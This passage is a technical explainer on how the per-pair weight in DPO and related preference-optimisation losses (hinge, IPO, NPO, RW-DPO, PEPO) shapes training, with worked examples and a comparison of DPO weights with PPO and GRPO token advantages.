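Other pairs can still provide some information about the strength of a preference. If a dataset contains many similar comparisons and the shorter answer wins 75% of them, a model that can't tell the cases apart will learn to prefer the shorter answer with a probability near 75%. Once it can fit each pair separately, the other pairs no longer keep the probability near that level.

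Researchers have tried to restore the missing information. Conservative DPO assumes that every label has the same fixed probability of being wrong. If that probability is 25%, each pair gets the average push above and settles at a margin of 11. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) instead trains a separate reward model to estimate how clear each preference is, then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by a factor that is larger for close calls and smaller for obvious ones. When the data contain both verdicts on a pair, this shifts the balance point as intended. When a pair has only one label, multiplying its loss by a fixed positive number changes how fast the margin grows, but there is still no finite margin at which it stops.

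### The same update with other weights

Several rivals to DPO differ from it, as far as the gradient is concerned, only in their weight. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, make this explicit by writing the loss on a pair as $f(\beta m)$ for some function $f$, usually a convex one. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(\beta m) = \beta f'(\beta m)\,\big[g^+ - g^-\big]$$

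Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are again the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The bracket is DPO's, and the weight is $-\beta f'(\beta m)$. They require $f'(0)$ to be negative, so that the first update favours the preferred response. These are the weights for $\beta = 0.1$, with a constant weight added for comparison:

| Loss | $f(u)$ | $m = 0$ | $m = 5$ | $m = 20$ | $m = 30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
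| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ | 0.05 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.005 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\, 1-u)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Constant weight | $-u/2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The hinge loss comes from sequence likelihood calibration, an older method that *SLiC-HF* (2023) adapted to human feedback. A pair has full weight until its margin reaches a threshold, here 10, and zero weight after that. If updates from other pairs bring the margin back below the threshold, the pair regains full weight. *SLiC-HF* also adds a supervised term that raises the likelihood of target responses, and this term stays active after the hinge loss reaches zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives a version of the loss with a reference model, recommends it partly because DPO's loss can converge slowly at large margins, as the table of training times above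 shows.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared error, and its weight shrinks steadily, reaches zero at a target margin and then turns negative. Past the target, the update lowers the probability of the preferred response and raises that of the rejected one, so the weight no longer changes only the update's strength. The table follows Tang, Guo and colleagues in placing the target at $1/\beta$. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the original loss as $(\beta m - \tfrac12)^2$, which puts the target at half that, or 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. Some versions leave out the factor of $\beta^2$ and use $(m - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. Kruzhilov points out that in those versions a smaller $\beta$ makes the first updates larger, the reverse of its effect in DPO.

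The differences are easiest to see in where one pair comes to rest, again with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Loss | 60% agree | 75% agree | 90% agree | All agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4 | 11 | 22 | no limit |
| Hinge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| IPO | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Constant weight | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Only DPO and IPO have targets that depend on the size of the majority, and only IPO's target stays finite when all labels agree. However, IPO gives the same target to every pair with a single label, which Rho considers too conservative for the most informative pairs.

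Kruzhilov shows that DPO's loss, divided by $\beta$, approaches the constant-weight loss as $\beta$ goes to zero. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, it approaches a hinge loss with its threshold at zero, which gives weight only to misranked pairs.

In a toy problem with a few options and a fixed preference between them, Tang, Guo and colleagues found that the hinge and squared losses held the model closer to the reference, as the last column would suggest. Losses with slowly fading tails, including DPO's, tended towards always choosing the same option. In their language model experiments on a summarisation task, the variants performed about equally well once each had a suitable $\beta$. The shape of the weight apparently matters less there than its overall strength, perhaps because ordinary training runs end long before the tails matter.

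### What happens without the fading

The original DPO paper supports the weight by comparing DPO with a baseline that lacks it. In this baseline, Rafailov and colleagues raised the log-probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the rejected one with constant, equal strength. They call the method unlikelihood, although it lacks the $-\log(1-p)$ penalty of standard unlikelihood training. It was usable for controlling sentiment, but on summarisation and dialogue it produced mostly meaningless text. The two sample summaries in the paper consist largely of the word "when" repeated. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this failure to the unconstrained push against rejected responses.

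That is a reasonable diagnosis, but the baseline differs from DPO in more than the fading. The reference model appears in DPO's gradient only inside the weight, so a constant weight removes the reference model from training. The baseline also pushes harder. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the DPO weight starts at 0.25, while the baseline's weight is always 1. Their optimiser, RMSprop, rescales gradients much as AdamW does, so it would have reduced some of this difference in strength.

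A constant weight doesn't always ruin training, either. Kruzhilov included one in a set of AdamW runs on HelpSteer3. It was the least stable of them but among the best at ranking held-out pairs. A model can rank pairs correctly and still write unreadable text, so the two results are compatible. The damage from a constant weight presumably depends on how hard and how long one trains with it.

A cleaner comparison comes from machine unlearning, where developers want a model to forget part of its training data. The obvious method is gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text with a constant weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take the DPO loss and delete the preferred response:

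$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(-\beta r)\big], \qquad r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y$ is the text to forget. Differentiating gives a weight of $2\sigma(\beta r)$. The weight starts at 1, as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.54 once the text's log-probability has fallen by 10, and 0.09 once it has fallen by 30. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the weight stays at 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent. The two methods differ only in this weight, so any difference in their results is due to it.

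Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified classifier, that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under negative preference optimisation, as in the one-pair model. They also tested both methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and must forget some of them. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, the model's general abilities quickly dropped to zero, and its answers turned to gibberish. Negative preference optimisation was much more stable. Methods based on it were the first to give reasonable results when the model had to forget half the data or more, though the best of them also used positive learning, by training on the data to be kept.

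Wang and colleagues applied endpoint probing to negative preference optimisation on the same benchmark, using Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The scores were positive at the checkpoints they measured over 70 steps, meaning that the updates kept moving the models towards the answers they would finally give, even though the loss doesn't specify a target answer. Purely negative training with a fading weight can therefore move a model in a consistent direction, at least over a run this short.

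DPO's weight is less protective than this might suggest, because it depends on the margin and not on how far the rejected response has already fallen. If both responses in a pair had lost 40 points of log-probability, an extreme case of likelihood displacement, the weight in negative preference optimisation would be down to 4% of its starting value. DPO's weight would still be 0.05 because the margin would still be zero, so DPO would push the rejected response down as hard as it did on the first step.

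## Whether the DPO weight is a regulariser or a reward signal

Rafailov and colleagues describe the DPO weight as a measure of error. The update gives the most weight to the pairs that the implicit reward ranks most wrongly. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues argue instead that the weight is unreliable as a reward and works mainly as a regulariser, limiting overfitting by reducing the update on pairs the model has already learned.

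This disagreement is partly about words. Wang and colleagues call the weight the implicit reward. For Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit reward is β times a response's log-ratio, and the weight shrinks as the preferred response's reward increases relative to the rejected one's. The weight isn't a reward under that definition. The remaining dispute is over whether the weight mainly helps the model correct its rankings or mainly stops it from overfitting, though it could do both.

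### Two kinds of regulariser

Some regularisers are penalties that change which model has the lowest loss. The KL penalty in RLHF is one of these, since even a model trained forever on that objective would not reach the highest possible reward. Other regularisers, such as early stopping, don't change which model has the lowest loss, but they change the path towards it and therefore the model that a finite run reaches. The effect of a penalty lasts however long training continues, but the effect of slower progress towards the lowest-loss model wears off.

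On ordinary preference data, the DPO weight can only be a reward signal. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider two responses where everyone prefers the first. The Bradley–Terry model can represent unanimity only with an infinite difference in reward. With that difference, the optimal policy gives the second response zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty that DPO is supposed to inherit has no effect on the solution for that pair.

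Sampled labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first response. A single label is always unanimous, and three labels are unanimous 52% of the time. The underlying problem is that the Bradley–Terry reward difference equals the log-odds of the preference, which have no upper limit. Raising the preference from 99% to 99.6% takes about the same increase in the reward difference as raising it from 50% to 73%.

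In mathematics, the labels are one-sided because an answer is either right or wrong. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies the same argument to mathematics. It adds that correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, so pushing a wrong solution's probability towards zero can damage the model more generally.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF may suffer less because its separate reward model is usually regularised. That model never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the labels perfectly, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. They mention early stopping as a practical remedy. DPO's fading weight resembles a gentle form of early stopping applied to each pair separately, though it only slows the margin's growth and doesn't limit how large the margin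 can get.

### When the weight does change the solution

The weight can affect the best solution when labels disagree. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) shows how, using a loss whose gradient multiplies each pair's push by

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)^\alpha}{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)^\alpha + \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)^\alpha}$$

This is the counterpart of the DPO weight in a method that keeps the reference model in a separate penalty. Like the DPO weight, it is large when the model favours the rejected response and shrinks as the model comes to favour the preferred one. The paper's theorems leave out the penalty. They assume that there are unlimited labels, that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and cover every possible pair, and that the model can set each response's probability independently. Under those conditions, the best model gives each response a probability proportional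 to $e^{r/\alpha}$.

If the better of two responses wins 75% of comparisons, the best model splits its probability between them 75 to 25 with $\alpha = 1$, and 90 to 10 with $\alpha = \tfrac12$. At $\alpha = 0$ the factor is a constant one half, and all the probability goes to the better response. How the weight fades therefore determines how strongly the finished model favours the majority's choice.

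A second theorem in the paper might seem to contradict this. Under that theorem, multiplying each pair's push by any further positive weight leaves the solution unchanged, provided the weight is symmetric, meaning it would be the same if the annotator had chosen the other response. One such weight in the paper is smaller for pairs in which both responses are improbable.

The DPO weight isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In the earlier example of a 75% majority, the margin settled where each minority label had three times the weight of a majority label. That balance depends on the ratio of the weights, so doubling both would preserve it but making them equal would not. The asymmetry makes the implicit reward match the strength of the preference, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' description better than it fits the idea that the weight limits overfitting.

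### How far the implicit reward can be trusted

Wang and colleagues object on theoretical grounds that the DPO objective is unbiased only at the optimal model. The model being trained is not yet optimal, so the DPO weights are computed from a reward that is still wrong.

The DPO weight is computed from the model's current, imperfect rewards, but so is the weight in ordinary reward model training. The gradient of a reward model's loss contains the factor $\sigma(r^- - r^+)$, where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are its current rewards for the preferred and rejected responses. Any logistic classifier learns like this, giving the most weight to the examples it currently gets most wrong. A weight can be a useful measure of error on the labelled pairs well before the reward used to compute it is accurate on other data.

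The objection has more force for responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can be expressed, up to a constant for each prompt, as the log-ratio between some language model and the reference model. DPO can therefore represent the right reward, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training on a limited dataset will find it.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) describe how, as DPO training continues, a lower loss may stop producing better answers, and the model can end up worse than it started. The loss on held-out pairs doesn't reliably show when to stop training either. They attribute the problem to DPO treating its reward estimates as exact. If one response scores slightly higher than another but its estimate is far less certain, the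 other response is the safer choice, but DPO has no way to prefer it.

Their method, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all of them rate well. It also changes the weight, by adding a positive number $\lambda$ inside the sigmoid:

$$w = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta m - \lambda)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.027 instead of 0.05, as if it had already reached a margin of 10. PEPO outperformed DPO on several models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the choice of $\lambda$ made little difference within the range that Barla and colleagues tried. The number of models in the ensemble mattered more. Making the weight shrink somewhat earlier apparently does not reduce over-optimisation much.

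There is some evidence that what DPO learns carries over to new kinds of text. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. With greedy decoding, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. With some randomness in sampling, the figures were 31% and 23%. But these win rates measure how well the models write, and a model could write well even if its implicit reward was bad at ranking summaries from other sources.

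Kruzhilov's constant-weight run, described earlier, comes closer to testing ranking. The trained model ranked held-out pairs well, so the implicit reward could generalise without the DPO weight, at least in that setting.

### Sorting pairs by weight

Wang and colleagues base their empirical argument on endpoint probing. At each checkpoint of the DPO run on Pythia-2.8B, they ranked the sampled training pairs by DPO weight, divided them into thirds and computed an endpoint score for each third.

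The third with the largest weights didn't consistently contribute the most to the final answers. Results were similar for Qwen3-1.7B. In PPO, by contrast, the tokens with the smallest weights had scores close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the DPO weight isn't a dependable reward, and propose that it mainly down-weights pairs whose margin is already large enough.

The first conclusion has some support. Each third's score already includes the weights, so if all the pairs pushed equally well towards the final answers per unit of weight, the heaviest third would have the highest score. When it doesn't, its pairs must push less effectively, perhaps because they are unusual, difficult or mislabelled.

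But the test has little power early in training, when all the margins are near zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, margins of −5, 0 and 5 give weights of 0.062, 0.050 and 0.038, so the thirds hardly differ in weight. The thirds are also small, at about 167 pairs each, because the researchers sampled 500 pairs at each checkpoint.

The experiment also doesn't test what Rafailov and colleagues claim. They say that a large weight marks a pair the model ranks wrongly. Correcting that mistake needn't bring the model closer to the answers it will eventually give to unrelated prompts, because the update might fix an exception that rarely comes up elsewhere. A better test of their claim would check whether training on heavily weighted pairs improves the model's ranking of similar pairs it hasn't trained on.

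The second conclusion, that the weight is a regulariser, is an interpretation of these scores. Wang and colleagues removed positive or negative learning from DPO and heavily weighted tokens from PPO, but they never trained DPO without its weight. They also didn't measure whether the weight narrows the gap in performance between training pairs and new ones. The 2026 revision of the paper concentrates on negative learning instead.

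The paper's summary of its argument also mistakenly describes well-learned pairs as having a small margin and therefore a small weight. Their weight is small because their margin is large, as the paper correctly states a few paragraphs earlier, so the slip doesn't affect the argument.

Shuffling the weights among the pairs in each batch would help to show whether the DPO weight acts as a regulariser or a reward signal. Updates would still weaken on average as training went on, but the weights would no longer favour misranked pairs. If the shuffled run did as well as ordinary DPO, the weakening alone would explain the benefit. If it did worse, matching each weight to its own pair must matter.

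### Why fixed weights lose their influence

Research on image and text classifiers also raises doubts about whether reweighting matters at all in large models. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. At first, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relationship to the answers. When the predictions for each weighting were combined by majority vote over random seeds, different weightings agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for individual networks that differed only in their random seed. The weights also lost their influence in a text model fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases.

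The weights lose influence because a large network can classify every training example correctly. A small model has to make mistakes somewhere, and the weights determine where. A network that makes no mistakes has no such trade-off, and it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident about every example. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of regulariser, because an L2 penalty gives the loss a finite best solution and dropout doesn't limit the parameters in the same way.

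Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If some straight boundary separates the classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, whatever the fixed weights. After $t$ steps on $n$ examples, the distance from that solution's direction is at most a constant times

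$$\frac{\log n + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \omega) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $\omega$ is the set of fixed weights, scaled to sum to one, $M$ limits how extreme they can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the width of the gap. The distribution $p^*$ measures how much each example determines the final boundary, and it concentrates on examples close to it. The weights affect only the numerator, so they change how fast training converges but not the boundary it converges to. Training is fastest when the weights are largest for examples near the boundary.

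Wang and colleagues cite this line of research, including a 2022 paper by Runtian Zhai and colleagues on why reweighting often fails to improve on ordinary training. This research doesn't show that the DPO weight is unimportant, for three reasons.

The most basic difference is that the DPO weight is itself the factor that fades as an example is learned, while these researchers studied a fixed weight that multiplies a fading factor already in their losses. If one pair's DPO loss is multiplied by 4, then in the one-pair model from the previous section the pair learns faster and its DPO weight fades sooner. Late in training, its margin is ahead by only $(\log 4)/\beta$, or about 14 when $\beta = 0.1$, and that lead stays the same while the margins keep growing. The fixed weight loses influence because the DPO weight counteracts it.

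The DPO weight changes during training and the others are fixed, but this doesn't fully explain how they differ. Xu and colleagues expect even weights that a model learns during training to lose their influence once they track how hard each example is.

Another reason is that their results mostly describe very long training. The bound shrinks as $1/\log t$, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. DPO runs typically make only a few passes through the data, so most end early in training, when Byrd and Lipton found that weights have a clear effect.

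Finally, the results assume that the model can fit every label. Xu and colleagues show that when no boundary separates the examples, the weights permanently affect the solution on the part of the data that the model can't separate. Preference data are often inseparable at first because similar pairs can have conflicting labels, although a large model may eventually memorise them.

### Fitting the exceptions

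Removing the built-in weight can change where training ends up. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at zero, and trains on ten preference pairs. The margin equals the first parameter in nine of the pairs, and twice the second parameter minus the first in the tenth.

With a constant weight, every step moves the parameters in the same direction, adding 0.8 to the first parameter for every 0.2 added to the second. This raises the margin on the nine common pairs by 0.8 and lowers the margin on the tenth by 0.4, so the longer the model trains, the more wrong it gets the tenth pair.

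With the DPO weight, the tenth pair's margin also falls at first. But the common pairs lose weight as the model learns them, while the tenth pair gains weight. Once its weight is more than 1.8 times that of a common pair, its margin starts to recover. In the long run the two parameters grow at the same rate, and the model ranks all ten pairs correctly.

In this example, the DPO weight makes the model fit its training data *more* completely. The model learns something useful if the tenth pair records a real exception, such as a prompt for which the longer answer is better, but it memorises an error if the pair is mislabelled.

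When a learned pair loses weight, it is fitted less strongly, but the remaining pairs get a larger share of the update. This shift towards the remaining pairs is the main weakness of the regulariser reading, and AdamW strengthens it, as the previous section explained.

### Mislabelled pairs

Mislabelled pairs tend to keep the largest weights. A model that has learned the general pattern in its data ranks the responses in these pairs in the opposite order to their labels, and DPO weights each pair as if the ranking were wrong rather than the label.

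Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and the model can't tell those pairs from the rest. Training settles at the same balance as when judges disagree. The wrong labels are outnumbered four to one, but each has four times the weight of a right one. The model stops at 80% confidence, which is how often the labels are right, so the mislabelled pairs keep it from becoming overconfident.

The benefit disappears once the model can distinguish individual pairs. The margin on correct pairs can then grow freely, and the large weights on the mislabelled pairs make the model memorise them. The same weight can therefore limit overconfidence early in training and encourage overfitting later.

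Wrong labels are hard to find and remove because a single label carries little information. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how well wrong labels can be detected. Even if we knew the true difference in reward $d$ between two responses, and right and wrong labels were equally common, the best possible guess about whether a label had been flipped would be wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a difference of 1 and 5% for a difference of 3. Finding every flipped label requires differences of about the logarithm of the number of pairs. For 20,000 pairs, this is roughly 10, a difference at which only about one person in 20,000 would disagree with the preference.

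Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability $q$ between 0 and 1, the probability that its label reports the true preference. The probability of the observed label is then $q\,\sigma(\beta m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, and differentiating its logarithm gives a push of

$$\beta\,\frac{(2q-1)\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{q\,\sigma(\beta m) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\beta m)}$$

This weight equals the DPO weight at $q = 1$ and is zero at $q = \tfrac12$. Below one half it is negative, so the update follows the opposite label, which goes beyond loss reweighting as defined here. Even a small doubt about the label greatly reduces the weight on badly misranked pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of −30, lowering $q$ from 1 to 0.8 cuts the weight from 0.095 to 0.012.

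The method starts from an ordinary DPO model. It leaves the reliability $q$ at exactly 1 for every pair that the model ranks as labelled or contradicts only mildly, and lowers it for the rest. Whether a contradiction counts as mild depends on the pair's margin divided by the typical spread of margins in the dataset. The method then alternates between updating the reliabilities and training the model.

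Luo and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, flipping up to 30% of the labels. A reward model compared each method's answers with those of DPO trained on the original labels, so a score of 50% means equally good. They included several other methods designed for unreliable labels. They gave conservative DPO and rDPO the true flip rate, which rDPO uses to correct the loss so that it is right on average. PLC-DPO blends each pair's loss with the loss for the opposite label, in proportions that depend on the pair's margin.

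| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The poor showing of conservative DPO is the surprise here. It is a regulariser in the stronger sense, because it gives each pair a finite target margin, yet it did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate. The way each method divides its effort suggests an explanation. Compare one misranked pair with $\beta m = -1$ and one learned pair with $\beta m = 1$, assuming a flip rate of 20%:

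| Method | Push on misranked pair ÷ push on learned pair | Win rate at 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | 7.7 | 36.6% |
| DPO | 2.7 | 41.7% |
| rDPO | 1.8 | 46.6% |
| RW-DPO, if it sets $q = 0.66$ for the misranked pair | 0.6 | 53.7% |

Of the four methods, those that concentrate less on misranked pairs did better with flipped labels. In rDPO, the push on learned pairs never fades to zero, so fading can't explain protection from this kind of noise. Four methods is a small sample, and they also differ in other ways, but we would expect this ordering if the DPO weight made models memorise wrong labels.

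Finding mislabelled pairs doesn't fully explain some of the results. On this language model, RW-DPO reduced the reliability of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of the pairs it singled out had correct labels. In simulations with a linear model, where only clear-cut pairs were flipped, it caught 95% of the flipped pairs, and 91% of the pairs it singled out were flipped. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than expected by chance, yet it did just as well as RW-DPO. Both methods also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped.

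Their advantage must therefore come partly from something other than detecting the artificial errors. UltraFeedback's original labels presumably contain some mistakes too. Pushing less hard on misranked pairs may also help even when the labels are right, because the model can't learn some of those pairs without distorting its other answers. Both methods ranked unflipped pairs slightly less accurately than DPO but wrote answers that the judge preferred, so a better implicit reward evidently doesn't always go with a better model.

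### Changing the weight in opposite directions

Other methods differ in which pairs they emphasise. FocalPO lowers the weight on misranked pairs and emphasises those the model already ranks correctly. AMaPO does the opposite, on the grounds that DPO wastes effort on pairs the model has already learned. Omni-DPO weights each pair by both its quality and how well the model has learned it. All three papers report improvements over DPO.

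These designs rest on different assumptions about why a model misranks a pair. Giving misranked pairs more weight makes sense if the labels are accurate and the model can learn what it is missing, while giving them less makes sense if the labels are noisy or the pairs are too difficult. The margin alone can't distinguish these cases, since a mislabelled pair and a real mistake by the model can have the same margin and therefore the same DPO weight.

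Extra information can help in setting the weights. Rho's Margin Adaptive DPO takes them from a separately trained reward model, so they no longer depend only on the model in training. However, the reward model learns from the same kind of labels and can share their errors. In mathematics, an automatic checker can confirm which answer is correct, so a misranked pair is much more likely to be a real mistake by the model, and the case for giving it a large weight is stronger.

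## How token-level advantages differ from a reward

PPO takes its weights from extra information of this kind, combining a reward model's score with the critic's estimates to give every token an advantage. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues argue that the sizes of these advantages carry meaningful information about training and that the DPO weight does not. But an advantage is not a reward, and using one instead of the other can even change whether training makes a token more or less likely.

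### From one reward to an advantage for each token

The critic estimates the final reward that the model can expect, given the tokens so far. Write $V_0$ for its estimate before the first token, $V_1$ for its estimate after one token, and so on, and let $R$ be the reward for the finished response of $T$ tokens. Leaving out the KL penalty, the simplest advantage for a token is the change in expected reward when the model adds it:

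$$\delta_t = V_t - V_{t-1} \ \text{ for } t < T, \qquad \delta_T = R - V_{T-1}$$

Suppose a response has three tokens and receives a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first token and 0.6 after the second. The tokens' advantages are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4. They add up to 0.5, the reward minus the expected reward at the start, because the two intermediate expected rewards cancel.

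The second token made success less likely, and the third made it more likely again. PPO with these advantages lowers the second token's probability even though the response succeeded. An update weighted by the reward would reinforce all three tokens equally.

In practice, PPO usually looks further ahead. Generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments, also counts later changes, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

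$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward before the token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.40 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +0.40 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.40 |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the second token's advantage is positive because it includes much of the later recovery in expected reward. It is negative only when $\lambda$ is below 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, each advantage is the final reward minus the expected reward before the token, so a response with the highest possible reward has no negative advantages unless the critic's estimates exceed that reward. How often PPO lowers the probability of tokens in successful responses therefore depends on $\lambda$.

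The sign of a token's advantage also depends on normalisation. Most implementations subtract the batch's average advantage from each token's advantage and divide by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.2, the second token's advantage of +0.18 becomes negative again.

The reward model is frozen, so it gives a response the same score throughout training, but the advantages of the response's tokens change as the policy changes. If the policy later learns to finish well from almost any partial response, the expected reward might be 0.9 at every point before the end. With $\lambda = 0$, the three tokens then have advantages of 0, 0 and +0.1, although the reward is still 1.

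Errors in the critic move credit between neighbouring tokens. If the critic puts the expected reward after the first token at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the advantages at $\lambda = 0$ become +0.4, −0.3 and +0.4. Their total is unchanged, but the first token's advantage is 0.1 too high and the second's is 0.1 too low. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the same error hardly changes the first token's advantage but still lowers the second's by 0.1.

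### Sorting tokens by the size of their advantage

Wang and colleagues tested what the sizes of the advantages contribute, using the PPO run on Pythia-2.8B from their endpoint-probing experiments. They scored the sampled tokens in thirds, as with the DPO pairs, but ranked them by absolute advantage. They also tracked the average signed advantage in each third.

| Tokens | Average advantage | Effect on the final answers |
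|---|---|---|
| Top third | negative | moves the model away, most strongly |
| Middle third | positive | moves the model away |
| Bottom third | small | close to none |

They read the top third as tokens that the model is unlearning. The middle third puzzled them more, because its tokens did better than expected on average, yet training on them made the final answers less likely. They suggest that the model reinforces these locally good choices for a while, then replaces them with better ones it finds later.

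The averages in the table are less informative than they look. Normalised advantages average zero over the batch, and the thirds contain equal numbers of tokens, so if the ranking covers the same batch, the three averages must sum to zero. With the bottom third near zero, a negative average in the top third requires a positive one in the middle. Both could arise because harmful mistakes are rarer than helpful choices but have advantages of larger magnitude, as when nine tokens have an advantage of +0.1 and one has −0.9.

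The middle third's score could also be negative even if its positive tokens were not replaced. Suppose the group has seven tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and three with −0.5, for an average of +0.2. If raising a typical positive token adds 0.01 to the log-likelihood of the final answers and raising a typical negative one adds 0.04, the positive tokens contribute +0.035 to the score and the negative ones −0.060. The total is −0.025, even though learning from each positive token makes the final answers more likely. This is consistent with the finding that positive learning as a whole moved the PPO model towards its final answers throughout training. Scoring the positive and negative tokens in each third separately would show whether this happened.

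The bottom third's score is small because its weights are small. Dividing each group's score by its total weight would give a fairer idea of how useful its tokens are.

### Removing or weakening a group

When Wang and colleagues trained without the top third, the win rate fell, and when they left out the middle third, training became unstable. They conclude that the top third supports exploration and the middle third keeps training steady, so both groups help the final model even though they push it away from its final answers.

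The experiment has no baseline for the damage caused by discarding tokens alone, because it didn't test removing the bottom third or a random third. The groups also differ greatly in total weight. If advantages followed a bell curve centred on zero, the top third would hold about 63% of the weight, the middle third 28% and the bottom third 9%.

Removing a group also changes the balance between positive and negative learning. The remaining advantages average above zero without the top third and below zero without the middle third. Too little negative learning could hinder exploration, and too much could destabilise training, as it did in the negative-only runs on mathematics. These effects could explain both results even if the size of an advantage has no special role.

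Controlled PPO, in this version of the paper, weakens a group instead of removing it. It multiplies the advantages of either the top or the middle third by a fixed factor. On Pythia, the illustrated factors were 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 for the top third and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the middle one. Weakening the top third worked better and was less sensitive to the choice of factor. Training was slightly less stable than with ordinary PPO in both cases. These are the win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, averaged over five runs with the best settings:

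| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 56.0% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Controlled PPO | 57.8% | 61.8% | 57.0% |

The gains on Pythia and Llama are about as large as the uncertainty from using 805 test prompts. The gain on Qwen is larger, but hybrid PPO gained almost as much on that model with settings that barely changed the update. Extra tuning could therefore explain much of the improvement in both methods.

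If the gain is real, its cause is still unclear. Under the bell-curve assumption, multiplying the top third of advantages by 0.3 removes 44% of the total weight, so the method might help simply by making the update smaller. It also reverses the order of some tokens, because a token just above the cut-off keeps only 30% of its weight while one just below keeps all of it. If the size of an advantage reliably showed how much a token matters, this reordering should make the results worse. A run that scaled all tokens down equally, with the same 44% cut in total weight, would separate the two effects.

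### GRPO puts the weight on prompts

GRPO has no critic and gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the three-token example, with a group mean of 0.5 and no division by the standard deviation, each token gets +0.5. Dividing by the response's length reduces each token's share to about +0.17, for a total of 0.5. The critic split the same total into +0.3, −0.2 and +0.4.

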